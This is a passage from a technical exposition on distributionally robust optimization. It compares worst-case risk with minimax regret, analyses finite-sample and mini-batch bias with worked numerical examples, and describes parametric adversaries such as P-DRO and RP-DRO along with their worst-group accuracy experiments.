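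The simplest Wasserstein guarantee uses the Lipschitz constant L, the most the loss can change per unit of distance. If the distribution shifts by at most r in Wasserstein-1 distance, which averages the distances moved, the risk rises by at most L times r. For example, if L = 0.5 and r = 0.1, a risk of 0.40 can rise to at most 0.45.

In a numerical test in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016), a divergence ball that allows new cases produced a worst-case distribution split into disconnected pieces, while the Wasserstein ball produced a more realistic one. An analyst who expects both kinds of shift can combine the two types of ball. Blanchet and colleagues attach a weight to each outcome and let the adversary change outcomes and weights together, with a penalty for the changes, as long as the weights still average 1.

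### The price of a large set

Enlarging W makes coverage more likely but loosens the bound. *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors* (Wang and Wang, 2022) describes this dilemma. At a cap of 4, model A's bound is 1.0, even if no shift occurs and the model's risk is 0.4.

*Structured Credal Learning* (2026) bounds how far an ERM model's risk under any distribution in the set can exceed the lowest risk under the training distribution. The bound is a sampling error plus the set's diameter, the largest total variation distance between two of its members. If the cases can be split into equal halves, a set with density ratios capped at B has diameter B − 1 for B up to 2. At B = 2 the diameter is 1, so the bound adds no information for losses between 0 and 1, where the excess can't be more than 1. CVaR still gives model A a bound of 0.65 at this cap because, unlike the diameter,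 it depends on the actual losses.

A very large set can also make the data irrelevant to the decision. Kuhn and colleagues recount a result by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal that, as the radius of a Wasserstein set goes to infinity, the robust investment choice is to divide the money equally among all available assets, whatever their past returns.

Larger uncertainty sets also require more data. For a divergence that grows like the k-th power of the density ratio, Duchi and Namkoong show that the fitted model's worst-case risk approaches the minimum at a rate of 1/√n if k is at least 2. At k = 1.5, where the set is larger, the rate is n to the power −1/3, so halving the gap takes eight times as much data instead of four times. Their lower bounds match these rates up to logarithmic factors, so no estimator can improve on them by more than such factors.

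### Low risk or low regret

Coverage guarantees a limit on the risk of the model DRO chooses, but another model might have done much better on the same test distribution. Let θ* be the best model under the true ratio. The regret is the amount by which the true risk of DRO's model exceeds that of θ*. DRO's model has a worst-case risk no higher than that of θ*, so under coverage the regret is at most the gap between the worst-case and true risks of θ*. For a small KL ball, Xue and Sun show that this bound grows with the square root of the radius and with the standard deviation of the loss of θ*, so it is weak when that loss is noisy.

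Agarwal and Zhang (2022) demonstrate this weakness in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* with an example where the task is to predict a number with low squared loss. The number is always 0.1 under one distribution, and 0 or 1 with equal probability under the other. The only available predictions are 0.3 and 0.6.

| Prediction | Risk, constant | Risk, coin flip | Worst risk | Regret, constant | Regret, coin flip | Worst regret |
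|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

DRO selects 0.6 because its worst-case risk is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. Both worst cases occur on the coin flip, and 0.25 of each risk is the variance of the coin, which no prediction can remove. Choosing 0.6 over 0.3 lowers the risk on the coin flip by 0.03 but raises the risk on the constant by 0.21. Agarwal and Zhang propose minimax regret optimisation (MRO), which minimises the largest regret over the set and selects 0.3.

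*Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) finds the same problem when estimating how a treatment's effect varies between people, using data from several sites. The worst-case risk includes the noise variance at the target site, so a few noisy sites can dominate the fit. *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (2024) gives another example, with four transformations of the data. Minimising the worst-case risk may return a classifier that is wrong half the time on all four, because no available classifier has a lower worst-case error. Uncertainty sets that let labels shift are especially vulnerable to label noise.

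Regret has its own weakness, which Agarwal and Zhang illustrate with a second example. The table sets a small constant in it to 0.01.

| Model | Risk under P₁ | Risk under P₂ | Worst risk | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| f₂ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| f₃ | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

MRO selects f₂, whose risk is 0.01 lower than f₃'s under P₁ but 0.5 higher under P₂. DRO selects f₃, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice. MRO goes wrong because f₁, which is perfect under P₁ and useless under P₂, makes every other model's regret under P₁ large. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that this can happen in practice when the lowest-risk models differ greatly between distributions, perhaps through overfitting.

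The two criteria also select different models in the running example. For a capped set, Agarwal and Zhang obtain the worst regret by applying the CVaR formula to the difference between a model's loss and a competitor's, then taking the largest value over competitors. Model A's losses minus model B's are −0.3, −0.2, −0.2 and 0.5. With B = 2, model A's worst regret is the mean of the two highest values, 0.15. Reversing the signs gives 0.25 for model B. MRO therefore selects model A, and continues to do so up to a cap of about 2.7, whereas DRO switches to model B at a cap of 1.2.

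The choice between regret and risk depends on why the best achievable risk varies across the set. If it varies because of noise that no model can remove, regret is the better measure. If a high risk is harmful whatever its cause, or the benchmark models are unreliable, the case for minimising risk is stronger.

Regret is also harder to compute, because the analyst needs the lowest achievable risk under every ratio. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm assigns a weight to each ratio in a finite set W. In each round it fits a model to the weighted data, then raises the weights of the ratios with the most regret. After T rounds the optimisation error is at most 2B√(ln|W|/T). Agarwal and Zhang suggest about n² rounds to make this error negligible.

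Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, call the repeated refitting impractical for large samples. Their method trains one reference model per distribution alongside the main model and updates all of them from a few fresh examples at a time. For convex problems with m distributions, the error after t rounds falls roughly as √(log m / t). However, *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) shows that minimising worst regret becomes NP-hard when labelled data come from several sources and the uncertainty set is defined by general convex constraints on the target.

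### What a finite sample adds to the bound

Agarwal and Zhang also work out what a sample of n cases from P can guarantee. They assume losses between 0 and 1 that change at a bounded rate with the prediction, and a finite W whose ratios are at most B. With high probability, the model that minimises the worst regret on the sample has, for every w in W,

regret ≤ lowest achievable worst regret + O( √(σ² d/n) + B d/n )

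Here σ² is the largest second moment E_P[w²] of any ratio in the set. The factor d grows with the logarithms of the size of the model class and the number of ratios. Bernstein's inequality bounds the error of a sample average using its variance and range. The proof applies it to the weighted losses, then extends the result to all models and ratios at once.

Since w is at most B and averages 1, its second moment, E_P[w²], is at most B and can be much smaller. If a group that makes up 0.1% of the training data becomes 100 times as common, B is 100 but E_P[w²] is only about 10.8. The second moment controls the error in large samples, and B matters mainly when n is small.

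DRO satisfies the same inequality with risk in place of regret, and the two guarantees differ most when the distributions have different noise levels. If the distributions are Gaussian with a common mean and different variances, MRO's bound under each distribution is that distribution's own variance plus the sampling error, whereas DRO's bound is the largest variance in the set, even for the least noisy distribution.

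The regret bound is tighter for squared loss and a convex class of models. The mean squared distance between a model's predictions and the best model's is at most the first model's regret, so the difference between the two models' losses varies less as that regret shrinks. The sampling error becomes √(r B d/n) + B d/n, where r is the lowest achievable worst regret. If r is zero, the regret falls as 1/n.

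Agarwal and Zhang contrast this with an example in which DRO's worst-case risk cannot converge faster than about 1/√n. Two groups have means 1 apart, every observation lies 1 above or below its group's mean, and the task is to choose one number with low squared loss. The midpoint is optimal, with a worst-case risk of 1.25. If the estimate misses the midpoint by ξ, the worst-case risk rises by |ξ| + ξ². The error ξ is close to an average of the noise, so both ξ and the excess risk are typically about 1/√n. Agarwal and Zhang formally state a slightly larger excess, √(ln n / n), with probability near 1, but their printed proof bounds ξ only from above.

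In this example, minimising the worst regret on the same sample misses the midpoint by about as much, and the worst regret also converges at 1/√n because r is 0.25. It can converge at 1/n only if a single model is nearly the best under every ratio in the set.

A drawback of the MRO bound is that the most extreme ratio in W determines the sampling error for every distribution. Agarwal and Zhang's scaled version divides the regret under each ratio w by a number that grows with w's second moment and maximum. If one model is best under every distribution, the sampling error for each distribution then depends on its own ratio. In correctly specified linear regression with no shift, the scaled version's error is comparable to that of ERM, apart from a term in ln|W|.

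### Choosing the set, and why data cannot certify it

The user has to choose the set from knowledge of the application, including which groups could grow, by how much, and whether new kinds of case could appear. A user who is unsure of the size can choose one that keeps the worst-case risk below a tolerable target, a rule that Gotoh and colleagues list among the existing ones. With a target of 0.6, model A is acceptable for density-ratio caps up to about 1.78, and model B for any cap. For model A, the user then has to judge whether any group of cases could become more than about 1.78 times as common. That question is easier to discuss with a hospital or a lender than a divergence radius.

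*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) derives the radius of the uncertainty set from data and proves that, with a chosen probability, the worst-case value is at least the true risk of the selected decision. The gap between this value and the best achievable risk shrinks as the set narrows. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the loss changes at a bounded rate with the outcome, and users have to justify these assumptions for their application.

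Training data alone can never establish that W contains the true density ratio w*. A sample from P has the same distribution whether the test ratio is (1, 1, 1, 1) or (0, 0, 0, 4), so any procedure that accepts W 95% of the time when w* is inside it will also accept W 95% of the time when w* is outside. Only the set of all density ratios is certain to contain w*, and its bound is the largest loss. Duchi and Namkoong add that it is usually impossible to collect data from the target before the model is in use.

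Unlabelled test inputs help only partly. Suppose cases 3 and 4 have the same input but different labels. The ratios (1, 1, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 2) then produce identical test inputs, but model A's risk is 0.225 under the first and 0.575 under the second. A user who sees only the inputs must make an assumption about the labels, such as covariate shift.

If model A's average loss on a large sample of labelled test cases is clearly above 0.65, the true ratio cannot satisfy the cap of 2, so coverage fails. A low average doesn't confirm coverage, because the ratio (4, 0, 0, 0) also breaks the cap but gives model A a risk of only 0.1.

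## How far off is a worst case computed from a sample?

The guarantee in the previous section requires the exact supremum of the risk under P. In practice the analyst has only a sample from P, and a training algorithm often uses only a small part of that sample at a time, so both work with an estimate of the worst-case risk. If the estimate is slightly wrong, DRO's choice of model is still sound, but the upper bound on the test risk is no longer guaranteed.

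### What an approximate worst case still guarantees

Let R(θ) be the true worst-case risk of model θ, and R̂(θ) an estimate of it. Suppose that, for every model, the estimate is never too high and at most ε too low:

R(θ) − ε ≤ R̂(θ) ≤ R(θ)

Let θ̂ be the model with the lowest estimate and θ* the model with the lowest true worst-case risk. Then

R(θ̂) ≤ R̂(θ̂) + ε ≤ R̂(θ*) + ε ≤ R(θ*) + ε

The first step holds because the estimate is at most ε too low, the second because θ̂ minimises the estimate, and the third because the estimate is never too high. The chosen model's worst-case risk is therefore within ε of the best possible. If the optimiser stops early, at a model whose estimate is δ above the lowest, the limit becomes ε + δ. If the optimiser reaches the minimum but the estimate can be off by ε in either direction, the limit is 2ε.

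The reported value R̂(θ̂) is less trustworthy than the model because it can be ε below the model's true worst-case risk. A test distribution inside the uncertainty set can therefore produce a risk above the reported value. R̂(θ̂) + ε is an upper bound, but computing it requires knowing ε.

If a search over the three ratios from the first section misses (0, 0, 2, 2), it estimates the worst-case risk as 0.40 for model A and 0.45 for model B, and so selects model A. Model A's true worst-case risk is 0.65, which is 0.25 above its estimate and 0.15 above model B's true worst-case risk of 0.50. The excess of 0.15 is within the limit set by the largest shortfall, which is 0.25 here.

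A slightly sharper version of the inequality explains some experimental results below. If s(θ) = R(θ) − R̂(θ) is the shortfall of the estimate for model θ, the same steps give

R(θ̂) − R(θ*) ≤ s(θ̂) − s(θ*)

A shortfall that is equal for every model therefore does not affect which model is chosen, however large it is. In the example the shortfalls are 0.25 and 0.05, and the search can pick the wrong model because they differ. The inequality holds whatever causes the shortfall, so it also covers a trained adversary that fails to find the worst ratio.

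### Searching over ratios errs downwards, and the dual errs upwards

Every ratio in the set gives a risk that is at most the supremum, so an incomplete search over ratios can underestimate the worst-case risk but cannot overestimate it. In the dual, every value of η gives an upper bound for CVaR, and every pair of λ and η gives one for an f-divergence ball. An analyst who knows P can therefore bound the worst-case risk from both sides. For model A with B = 2, the ratio (2, 0, 0, 2) gives a lower bound of 0.55 and η = 0.5 gives an upper bound of 0.75. Better choices of the ratio and η narrow this interval until both bounds equal 0.65.

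With a sample, the dual keeps its upward direction only if η does not depend on that sample. For a fixed η, the sample version of the dual is an ordinary average, so its expected value is the dual value under P, which is at least the CVaR. Minimising over η on the same sample reverses the direction. In each sample, the minimum is at most the value at the η that is best for P. Averaging over samples gives

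E[ min over η of the sample dual ] ≤ min over η of E[ the sample dual ] = CVaR

Levy and colleagues attribute the bias of every objective of this kind to the order in which the infimum and the expectation are taken. The two do not commute in general, and taking the infimum first gives the lower result.

An analyst draws a batch of two cases independently from the four in the running example. Under P, η = 0.3 is optimal for model A. With B = 2, the sample dual at that η is 0.3 plus 0.7 for each occurrence of case 4 in the batch. If the analyst instead fits η to the batch, the sample dual is the higher of the two losses.

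| Batch of two | Probability | η fixed at 0.3 | η fitted to the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No case 4 | 9/16 | 0.30 | 0.244 on average |
| One case 4 | 6/16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two of case 4 | 1/16 | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| Expected value | | 0.65 | 0.575 |

The 1.70 looks absurd because no loss exceeds 1. It comes from giving both cases a weight of 2, which no distribution on that batch can do. But it offsets the batches that happen to miss the bad case, and fitting η removes both the value and the offset.

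To restore an upper bound, the analyst can split the data, fit the model and η on one part, and evaluate the dual on the other with both held fixed. This gives an unbiased estimate of a number that is at least the true CVaR. The estimate can still fall below that number by chance, so the analyst adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded independent quantities is likely to differ from its mean. For losses and η between 0 and 1, a margin of B(1 − η)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) on n held-out cases is enough with probability 1 − δ. With B = 2, η = 0.3, 1,000 held-out cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.054. The same method works for f-divergence balls if λ and η are both fixed beforehand, but the margin has a different width.

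### The bias of small batches

Most large models are trained on mini-batches, small random samples of the training data drawn afresh at each step. This causes no bias in ERM because the objective is a plain average. In DRO, the natural procedure is to find the worst ratio within each batch and weight the batch's losses by it. This minimises the expected worst-case risk of a batch instead of the worst-case risk itself.

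The table gives these expected values for the two models with B = 2, with cases drawn independently.

| Batch size | Model A | Model B | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.450 | A |
| 2 | 0.575 | 0.475 | B |
| 4 | 0.609 | 0.481 | B |
| 8 | 0.630 | 0.486 | B |
| 100 | 0.646 | 0.496 | B |
| True worst-case risk | 0.650 | 0.500 | B |

With one case per batch, the only density ratio that averages 1 is 1, so the objective is the plain mean and DRO becomes ERM. With two cases per batch, the computed worst-case values are still well below the true ones, but the models are already in the right order.

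Levy and colleagues bound the shortfall for batches of n cases when losses lie between 0 and M. Ignoring constant factors, it is at most

- M/√(αn) for CVaR at level α, or M√(B/n) in terms of the cap;
- M√((1 + ρ) log n / n) for a chi-square ball of radius ρ;
- M²/(λn) for a chi-square penalty with coefficient λ.

The second bound follows from the first. The chi-square objective is an average of CVaRs at different levels, so its bias is at most a similar average of CVaR biases.

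These bounds are tight up to constants, and for the chi-square ball, up to a logarithmic factor as well. For CVaR, the hardest case is a loss of M with probability α and 0 otherwise. The worst distribution puts all its weight on the bad cases, so the true CVaR is M. A batch with more bad cases than expected still gives M, but a batch with fewer gives proportionally less, so the errors never cancel. With M = 1 and α = 0.1, a batch of 50 contains five bad cases on average, but because the number varies, the expected batch value is 0.83 instead of 1.

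The penalty's bias falls faster, as 1/n, because its dual is smooth in η. The dual is almost flat near its minimum, so an error of about 1/√n in η changes its value by only about 1/n. CVaR has the same rate if the losses have no gaps around the threshold, or more precisely, if the quantile function, which gives the loss at each percentile, changes at a bounded rate there. Model A fails this condition because its threshold at B = 2 falls in the gap between 0.2 and 0.3. Its shortfall is 0.004 at a batch size of 100 and 0.002 at 400, so quadrupling the batch only halves the shortfall. If the quantile function changes at a bounded rate everywhere, the 1/n rate holds for all three objectives and does not depend on the size of the uncertainty set.

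### Correcting the bias, and what it costs

By the transfer inequality, a batch large enough to keep the shortfall below ε/2 is enough, provided the optimiser gets within ε/2 of the batch objective's minimum. For CVaR in the worst case, this requires batches of order M²/(αε²), which takes a lot of computation if every step needs a new batch.

Multilevel Monte Carlo gives the same expected gradient as a large batch while usually drawing a small one. The gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes with the model's parameters, and each training step follows an estimate of it. The method adds a random correction to the gradient from a small batch of n₀ cases:

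1. Draw a whole number J that is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4 and so on, up to a maximum.
2. Draw n₀ · 2^J cases and compute the robust gradient on all of them.
3. Subtract the average of the robust gradients on the two halves of this batch. The difference estimates how much doubling the batch changes the answer.
4. Divide the difference by the probability of the J drawn, and add it to the gradient from the first n₀ cases.

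Because of the division, the corrections add up, on average, to the entire difference between the small batch and the largest one. The same method can estimate the risk itself. For model A, starting from batches of one, the first three doublings add 0.175, 0.034 and 0.021 to 0.400, which gives the 0.630 of a batch of eight. If J stops at 3, the procedure draws four cases on average instead of eight. The reduction grows with the size of the target batch. To match batches of 10,240 starting from 10, the procedure needs an average of 110 cases. The only bias left is that of the largest batch.

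The corrections add variance, because a rare large J multiplies its correction by a large number. Levy and colleagues prove that this variance stays under control for CVaR and the chi-square penalty, since the corrections shrink as batches grow. The variance does not stay under control for the chi-square ball. They construct an example in which even the ordinary batch gradient keeps fluctuating as the batch grows, because the presence or absence of one rare case changes all the other weights. For the ball they therefore minimise the penalised objective plus λρ over the model and λ together. They divide the range of λ into intervals whose upper end is twice the lower end, solve the problem on each, and keep the best result.

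The gradient counts given earlier for convex losses are for the multilevel method. The next table compares them with the counts for other methods and with the lower bounds, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The dual method takes ordinary stochastic gradient steps on the model and η together.

| Objective | Entire training set of N cases at each step | Dual method | Multilevel method | Lower bound for any method |
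|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | N/ε² | 1/(α²ε²) | 1/(αε²) | 1/(αε²) |
| Chi-square penalty | N/ε² | 1/(λ²ε²) | 1/(λε²) | 1/(λε²) |
| Chi-square ball | N/ε² | no comparable guarantee | ρ/ε³ | ρ/ε² |

At α = 0.01, the dual method's guarantee allows for 100 times as much computation as the multilevel method's. The lower bounds apply to algorithms that access the distribution only by drawing cases and evaluating losses and gradients on them. For CVaR, the proof uses two distributions that are hard to tell apart but require different models, and it holds even with a single parameter. The multilevel method is therefore as good as possible for the first two objectives, up to the ignored factors. For the ball, the upper and lower bounds differed by a factor of 1/ε in 2020.

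### What happened on digits and ImageNet

The 2020 experiments trained linear classifiers on features from existing neural networks. One dataset mixed 60,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection with 600 typed digits. The other was ImageNet, about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Levy and colleagues counted how many passes through the training data each method needed to come within 2% of the best value of the robust objective.

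| Objective | Digits, best mini-batch | Digits, full data each step | ImageNet, best mini-batch | ImageNet, full data each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 115 | 1,035 | 9 | 245 |
| Chi-square ball | 60 | 570 | 5 | 160 |
| Chi-square penalty | 104 | 1,680 | 5 | 180 |

Mini-batches needed between 9 and 36 times fewer gradient evaluations than the full-data method. On ImageNet with the penalty, batches of 5,000 took 16.5 minutes and the full-data method took 380 minutes.

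The bias of the solutions became small at surprisingly modest batch sizes. On ImageNet, batches of 10 reached the 2% target for all three objectives. On the digits, batches of 10 never reached the target with the penalty, but batches of 50 did. With the chi-square ball, even batches of 50 missed it. Models trained on batches of 10 digits also performed more like ERM on new data, as the limiting case of one example per batch would suggest.

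The multilevel method has an optimal guarantee but was slower in practice. With the penalty, it did not come within 2% on either dataset during the runs, because its higher variance outweighed the reduction in bias. The theory is a poor guide to choosing between methods here, since the guarantee covers loss distributions much worse than these. The theory did predict the weakness of the dual method, which fell further behind mini-batches as the uncertainty set grew.

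Small batches seem to succeed because the batch objective has nearly the same minimiser as the true one, even though their values are far apart. The researchers took the final models from training with batches of 10 and compared their worst-case risk on the full training data with the average over many batches of various sizes. At small sizes the difference was large, as the bounds allow, so the success can't be explained by the two objectives being close. The researchers suggest that the shortfall is nearly constant across models, which by the sharper inequality above would leave the minimiser almost unchanged, but they did not test this.

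A practitioner can therefore train on batches of a few dozen or a few hundred cases, but should not report the average batch objective as a worst-case risk. Computing the worst ratio once over the full dataset after training removes the batch bias with little extra computation.

The better optimisation had mixed results. On digits, DRO reduced the worst subgroup's loss by 17.5% to 27% compared with ERM, but improved its accuracy only slightly. On the ten worst ImageNet classes, DRO reduced the loss by 5% to 10% and raised accuracy by about 4 points, while average accuracy fell by roughly 1 point.

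### The training set is also a sample

A worst-case risk computed over the full training set is still an estimate of the worst-case risk under P, so the bias bounds apply with n equal to the size of the training set. Choosing the model on the same data adds another downward bias, because the minimum over models is another infimum inside the expectation. So on average, the lowest worst-case risk on the training set is below the lowest that any model can achieve under P.

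The worst case estimated from a particular training set can be too high as well as too low, whereas the average estimate over many batches is never too high. The transfer inequality then needs a two-sided error bound that holds for all models at once, because the minimiser will tend to be a model whose worst case the sample underestimates.

*The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) shows that only about nα of the n cases in a sample carry information about the tail that CVaR averages. For one model with losses up to M, the statistical error is of order M/√(nα), and for K models it grows by a factor of √log(2K). With 10,000 cases and α = 0.01, the effective sample size is 100. Changing one case can then move the sample CVaR by up to M/100, compared with M/10,000 for the ordinary mean. Raising the density-ratio cap, 1/α, from 2 to 20 requires about ten times as much data for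 the same precision.

The rates of Duchi and Namkoong in the previous section are slower for small k because the dual for f-divergence balls contains the average of (ℓ − η)+ raised to the power k* = k/(k − 1). This power is 2 for k = 2 and 3 for k = 1.5, and a higher power makes the average depend more on rare, large losses. The general rate is n to the power −1/max(k*, 2), up to a logarithmic factor.

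Their lower bounds rest on an event that is rare in the sample but important in the worst case. Suppose the loss is 1 in one case out of 1,000 and 0 otherwise. The worst-case risk is 0.002 with the cap B = 2, 0.046 for the chi-square ball with ρ = 1, and 0.092 for the ball with k = 1.5 and the same radius. But a sample of 1,000 cases contains no bad case with probability 0.37, and the estimate is then zero for all three sets. No estimator can recover what such a sample misses. For events of frequency 1/n, the amount missed shrinks like n to the power −1/k*. At k = 1.5, a thousand times as much data reduces it only about 11-fold.

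These rates describe the least favourable distribution. For a fixed distribution, Duchi and Namkoong also prove that the fitted parameters converge at the usual 1/√n rate with approximately normal error, so the analyst can compute confidence intervals. The result requires a unique best model, a smooth dual with a well-defined minimum, and finite moments of the loss up to order 2k*. At k = 1.5 this means a finite sixth moment, which is a mild assumption for bounded losses but a demanding one for heavy-tailed losses.

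The constants in the finite-sample theorem are too large for its bound to serve as an error margin. For a single model with losses between 0 and 1, a chi-square ball with ρ = 1 and a million cases, the theorem limits the error to about 0.43 with 90% probability. The theorem is useful for comparing uncertainty sets and sample sizes, but the held-out dual gives a much smaller margin for a particular model.

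For a bound that holds for all models at once, Duchi and Namkoong count how many representative loss functions are needed so that every model's loss is close to one of them on every possible case. This covering number can be infinite even for a simple class. Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, give the example of classifiers that output 1 inside an interval of the real line and 0 outside. Any two different intervals give different outputs at some point, so no finite list of representatives comes close to all of them. The bound is then uninformative, although the class is easy to learn.

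Zhou and Liu replace the covering number with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the losses in a class can match random plus and minus signs on a sample. It depends on typical cases instead of the worst point, so it remains small for intervals. The resulting bound shrinks more slowly, at a rate of n to the power −1/(2k*). For chi-square this is n to the power −1/4, compared with −1/2 before, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data instead of four. The rate is slower because the proof first bounds the error in an average, at 1/√n, and then takes its k*-th root. Zhou and Liu give no matching lower bound, so the slower rate may be due more to the proof than to the problem.

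Zhou and Liu's worked examples are linear classifiers, Gaussian kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer. They bound the Rademacher complexity of these classes using the same kind of covering numbers as before. Those numbers are finite here, so Duchi and Namkoong's faster rate also applies, and the new theorem mainly helps with classes like the intervals. In simulations with linear classifiers, Zhou and Liu found that the test loss fell faster with sample size when k was larger, as both theories predict. The generalisation gap grew with the number of features and shrank when they penalised large coefficients.

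These bounds all assume that losses have an upper limit. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, drop that assumption for CVaR and require only a finite moment of order 1 + s, with s between 0 and 1. The excess risk then falls as n to the power −s/(1 + s), multiplied by 1/α, and they prove that no method can improve the rate in general. As s approaches 1, the condition approaches finite variance and the rate approaches 1/√n. With s = 0.5, the rate is n to the power −1/3. The factor 1/α is also larger than the 1/√α for bounded losses, so reducing α raises the bound more sharply when losses are heavy-tailed.

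Mulumudi and colleagues trace part of the error to the threshold η. A small error in estimating η from the sample wrongly places some cases inside or outside the tail, and the effect depends on how the losses are distributed near the threshold. They also show that even if one model is clearly best under P, a single extreme observation can make another model score better on the sample, and the probability of this falls only as a power of the sample size. Capping extreme losses and taking the median of estimates from separate blocks of data protects the estimated risk against a limited share of corrupted cases, but it cannot supply tail cases that the sample lacks.

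## What happens when a trained model searches for the worst ratio?

The exact worst ratio for a cap or a divergence ball depends only on each case's loss, so mislabelled examples gain weight along with neglected groups. A parametric adversary replaces the exact solution with a second model, which uses one set of parameters ψ (psi) to compute every case's ratio from its input and label. Similar cases therefore tend to receive similar ratios. The analyst trains the two models side by side, one to lower the weighted loss and the other to raise it.

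### A generative model as the adversary

Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021) proposed parametric DRO (P-DRO) in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Its adversary is a generative model, which models the whole data distribution. For text, the adversary is a language model that takes a label followed by a sentence and returns the probability q_ψ(x, y) of the pair.

The density ratio is q_ψ/p, but p is unknown. P-DRO therefore first fits the language model to the training data, which gives parameters ψ₀, and then uses q_ψ/q_ψ₀ as the weight. This weight averages 1 under the fitted model instead of under P, so it is a density ratio with respect to P only to the extent that the fitted model matches P. Training starts at ψ = ψ₀, where every weight is 1, so the first step is the same as in ERM. P-DRO trains the classifier only on real sentences from the training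 data, because an adversary that started to generate nonsense would ruin a classifier trained on its output.

With a KL penalty of strength τ (tau), the worst distribution is the exponentially tilted one, which weights each case in proportion to exp(ℓ/τ). P-DRO trains the adversary to imitate it by giving each training sentence this weight and maximising the weighted log-likelihood. This minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction to the one the derivation requires, and Michel and colleagues call it a "rather crude approximation". They adopted it because the exact objective was unstable. They tested both objectives on 10,000 points from two groups, one 50 times as common as the other. With the exact objective and an unconstrained adversary, a linear classifier performed at chance. Adding a KL limit gave an average accuracy of 58% on the worse group, with a standard deviation of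 9 points between runs. The crude objective gave 64%, with a standard deviation of 1 point.

The adversary doesn't have to be a good generative model. In one experiment, a small adversary predicted text far worse than the standard one, with a perplexity of 227 instead of 50 (lower is better). The classifier trained against the small adversary had 44% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 35% for the one trained against the standard adversary.

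### A network that outputs the ratio

P-DRO needs a model that can compute exact probabilities, which proved too slow for images. The following year, Michel and colleagues proposed ratio-based P-DRO (RP-DRO), which skips the generative model and trains a network to output the ratio itself. The network can have the same architecture as the classifier. Each training step uses a batch of n examples:

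1. The classifier gives each example a loss ℓᵢ, and the adversary gives it a score fᵢ, which can be any real number.
2. The weight of example i is rᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σ exp(fⱼ), where the sum runs over the batch. The exponential makes the weights positive, and the division makes them sum to 1, so n·rᵢ estimates the density ratio.
3. The objective is Σ rᵢ ℓᵢ − τ Σ rᵢ log rᵢ. The first term is the weighted loss. The second penalises unequal weights, because Σ rᵢ log rᵢ is their KL divergence from equal weights minus the constant log n.
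4. The classifier takes one gradient step to lower the weighted loss, and at the same time the adversary takes one to raise the objective.

Normalising within the batch avoids running the adversary on the whole training set at every step. The researchers also tried penalising batches whose average weight strayed from 1, but even the best penalty strength did slightly worse than normalising. As in P-DRO, nothing guarantees that simultaneous steps reach an equilibrium when both models are neural networks.

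Without the penalty, the derivative of the objective with respect to fᵢ is rᵢ(ℓᵢ − L), where L is the weighted average loss of the batch. The adversary therefore raises the scores of examples with above-average losses. For model A, with losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 and equal starting weights, the four derivatives are −0.075, −0.05, −0.025 and 0.15. If the adversary must give cases 1 and 4 the same score, their derivatives add up to 0.075, so the easiest case gains weight along with the hardest.

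If the adversary could give every example its own score and always found the optimum, the scores would be fᵢ = ℓᵢ/τ plus a constant, which is exponential tilting again. RP-DRO would then be KL-penalised DRO computed within batches. RP-DRO behaves differently only because the network cannot represent that solution or does not reach it.

### A limited family and an early stop

These two causes of shortfall add up. Let R(θ) be the worst-case risk over the intended uncertainty set W, R_F(θ) the supremum over the ratios in W that the adversary can represent, and R̂(θ) the value its search returns. Then

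R(θ) − R̂(θ) = [R(θ) − R_F(θ)] + [R_F(θ) − R̂(θ)]

The first bracket is the loss from a limited family, and the second is the loss from an incomplete search. More computation reduces only the second.

Suppose the adversary can only reweight cases 1 and 4 against cases 2 and 3, with a cap of B = 2. Its ratios then have the form (a, 2 − a, 2 − a, a), and model A's risk is 0.25 + 0.15a. This risk is highest at a = 2, where it reaches 0.55. The true worst-case risk is 0.65, so restricting the ratios to this form makes the estimate 0.10 too low. If the search stops at a = 1.2, the estimate falls to 0.43, a further 0.12 too low.

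Model B, with losses 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, has a risk of 0.45 under all these ratios. The complete search therefore ranks B ahead of A, as the exact worst case does, but the search that stops early ranks A first. The transfer inequality in the previous section bounds the resulting increase in worst-case risk by the difference between the two models' total shortfalls.

If the intended set is a cap or a divergence ball, the exact worst ratio on a held-out sample is easy to compute for a fixed model, so an analyst can measure the total shortfall on that sample after training. The analyst can instead define the uncertainty set as the adversary's family. The first bracket is then zero by definition, but the guarantee no longer covers ratios outside the family, and few people could say which shifts a neural network's family contains.

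### Worst-group accuracy on four datasets

The 2022 experiments used two text and two image datasets, each with a small group on which ordinary training does badly:

- BiasedSST is the film-review dataset from the first section. The researchers put "so," in front of 95% of the negative training reviews and 5% of the positive ones. (The main text of the 2022 paper gives the opposite direction, but its appendix agrees with this construction from 2021.)
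- FDCL18 contains about 100,000 tweets labelled hateful, abusive, normal or spam. The groups combine the label with the English dialect that an automatic classifier assigned.
- Waterbirds contains photographs of land birds and water birds, usually against a matching background. The hard cases are those that don't match.
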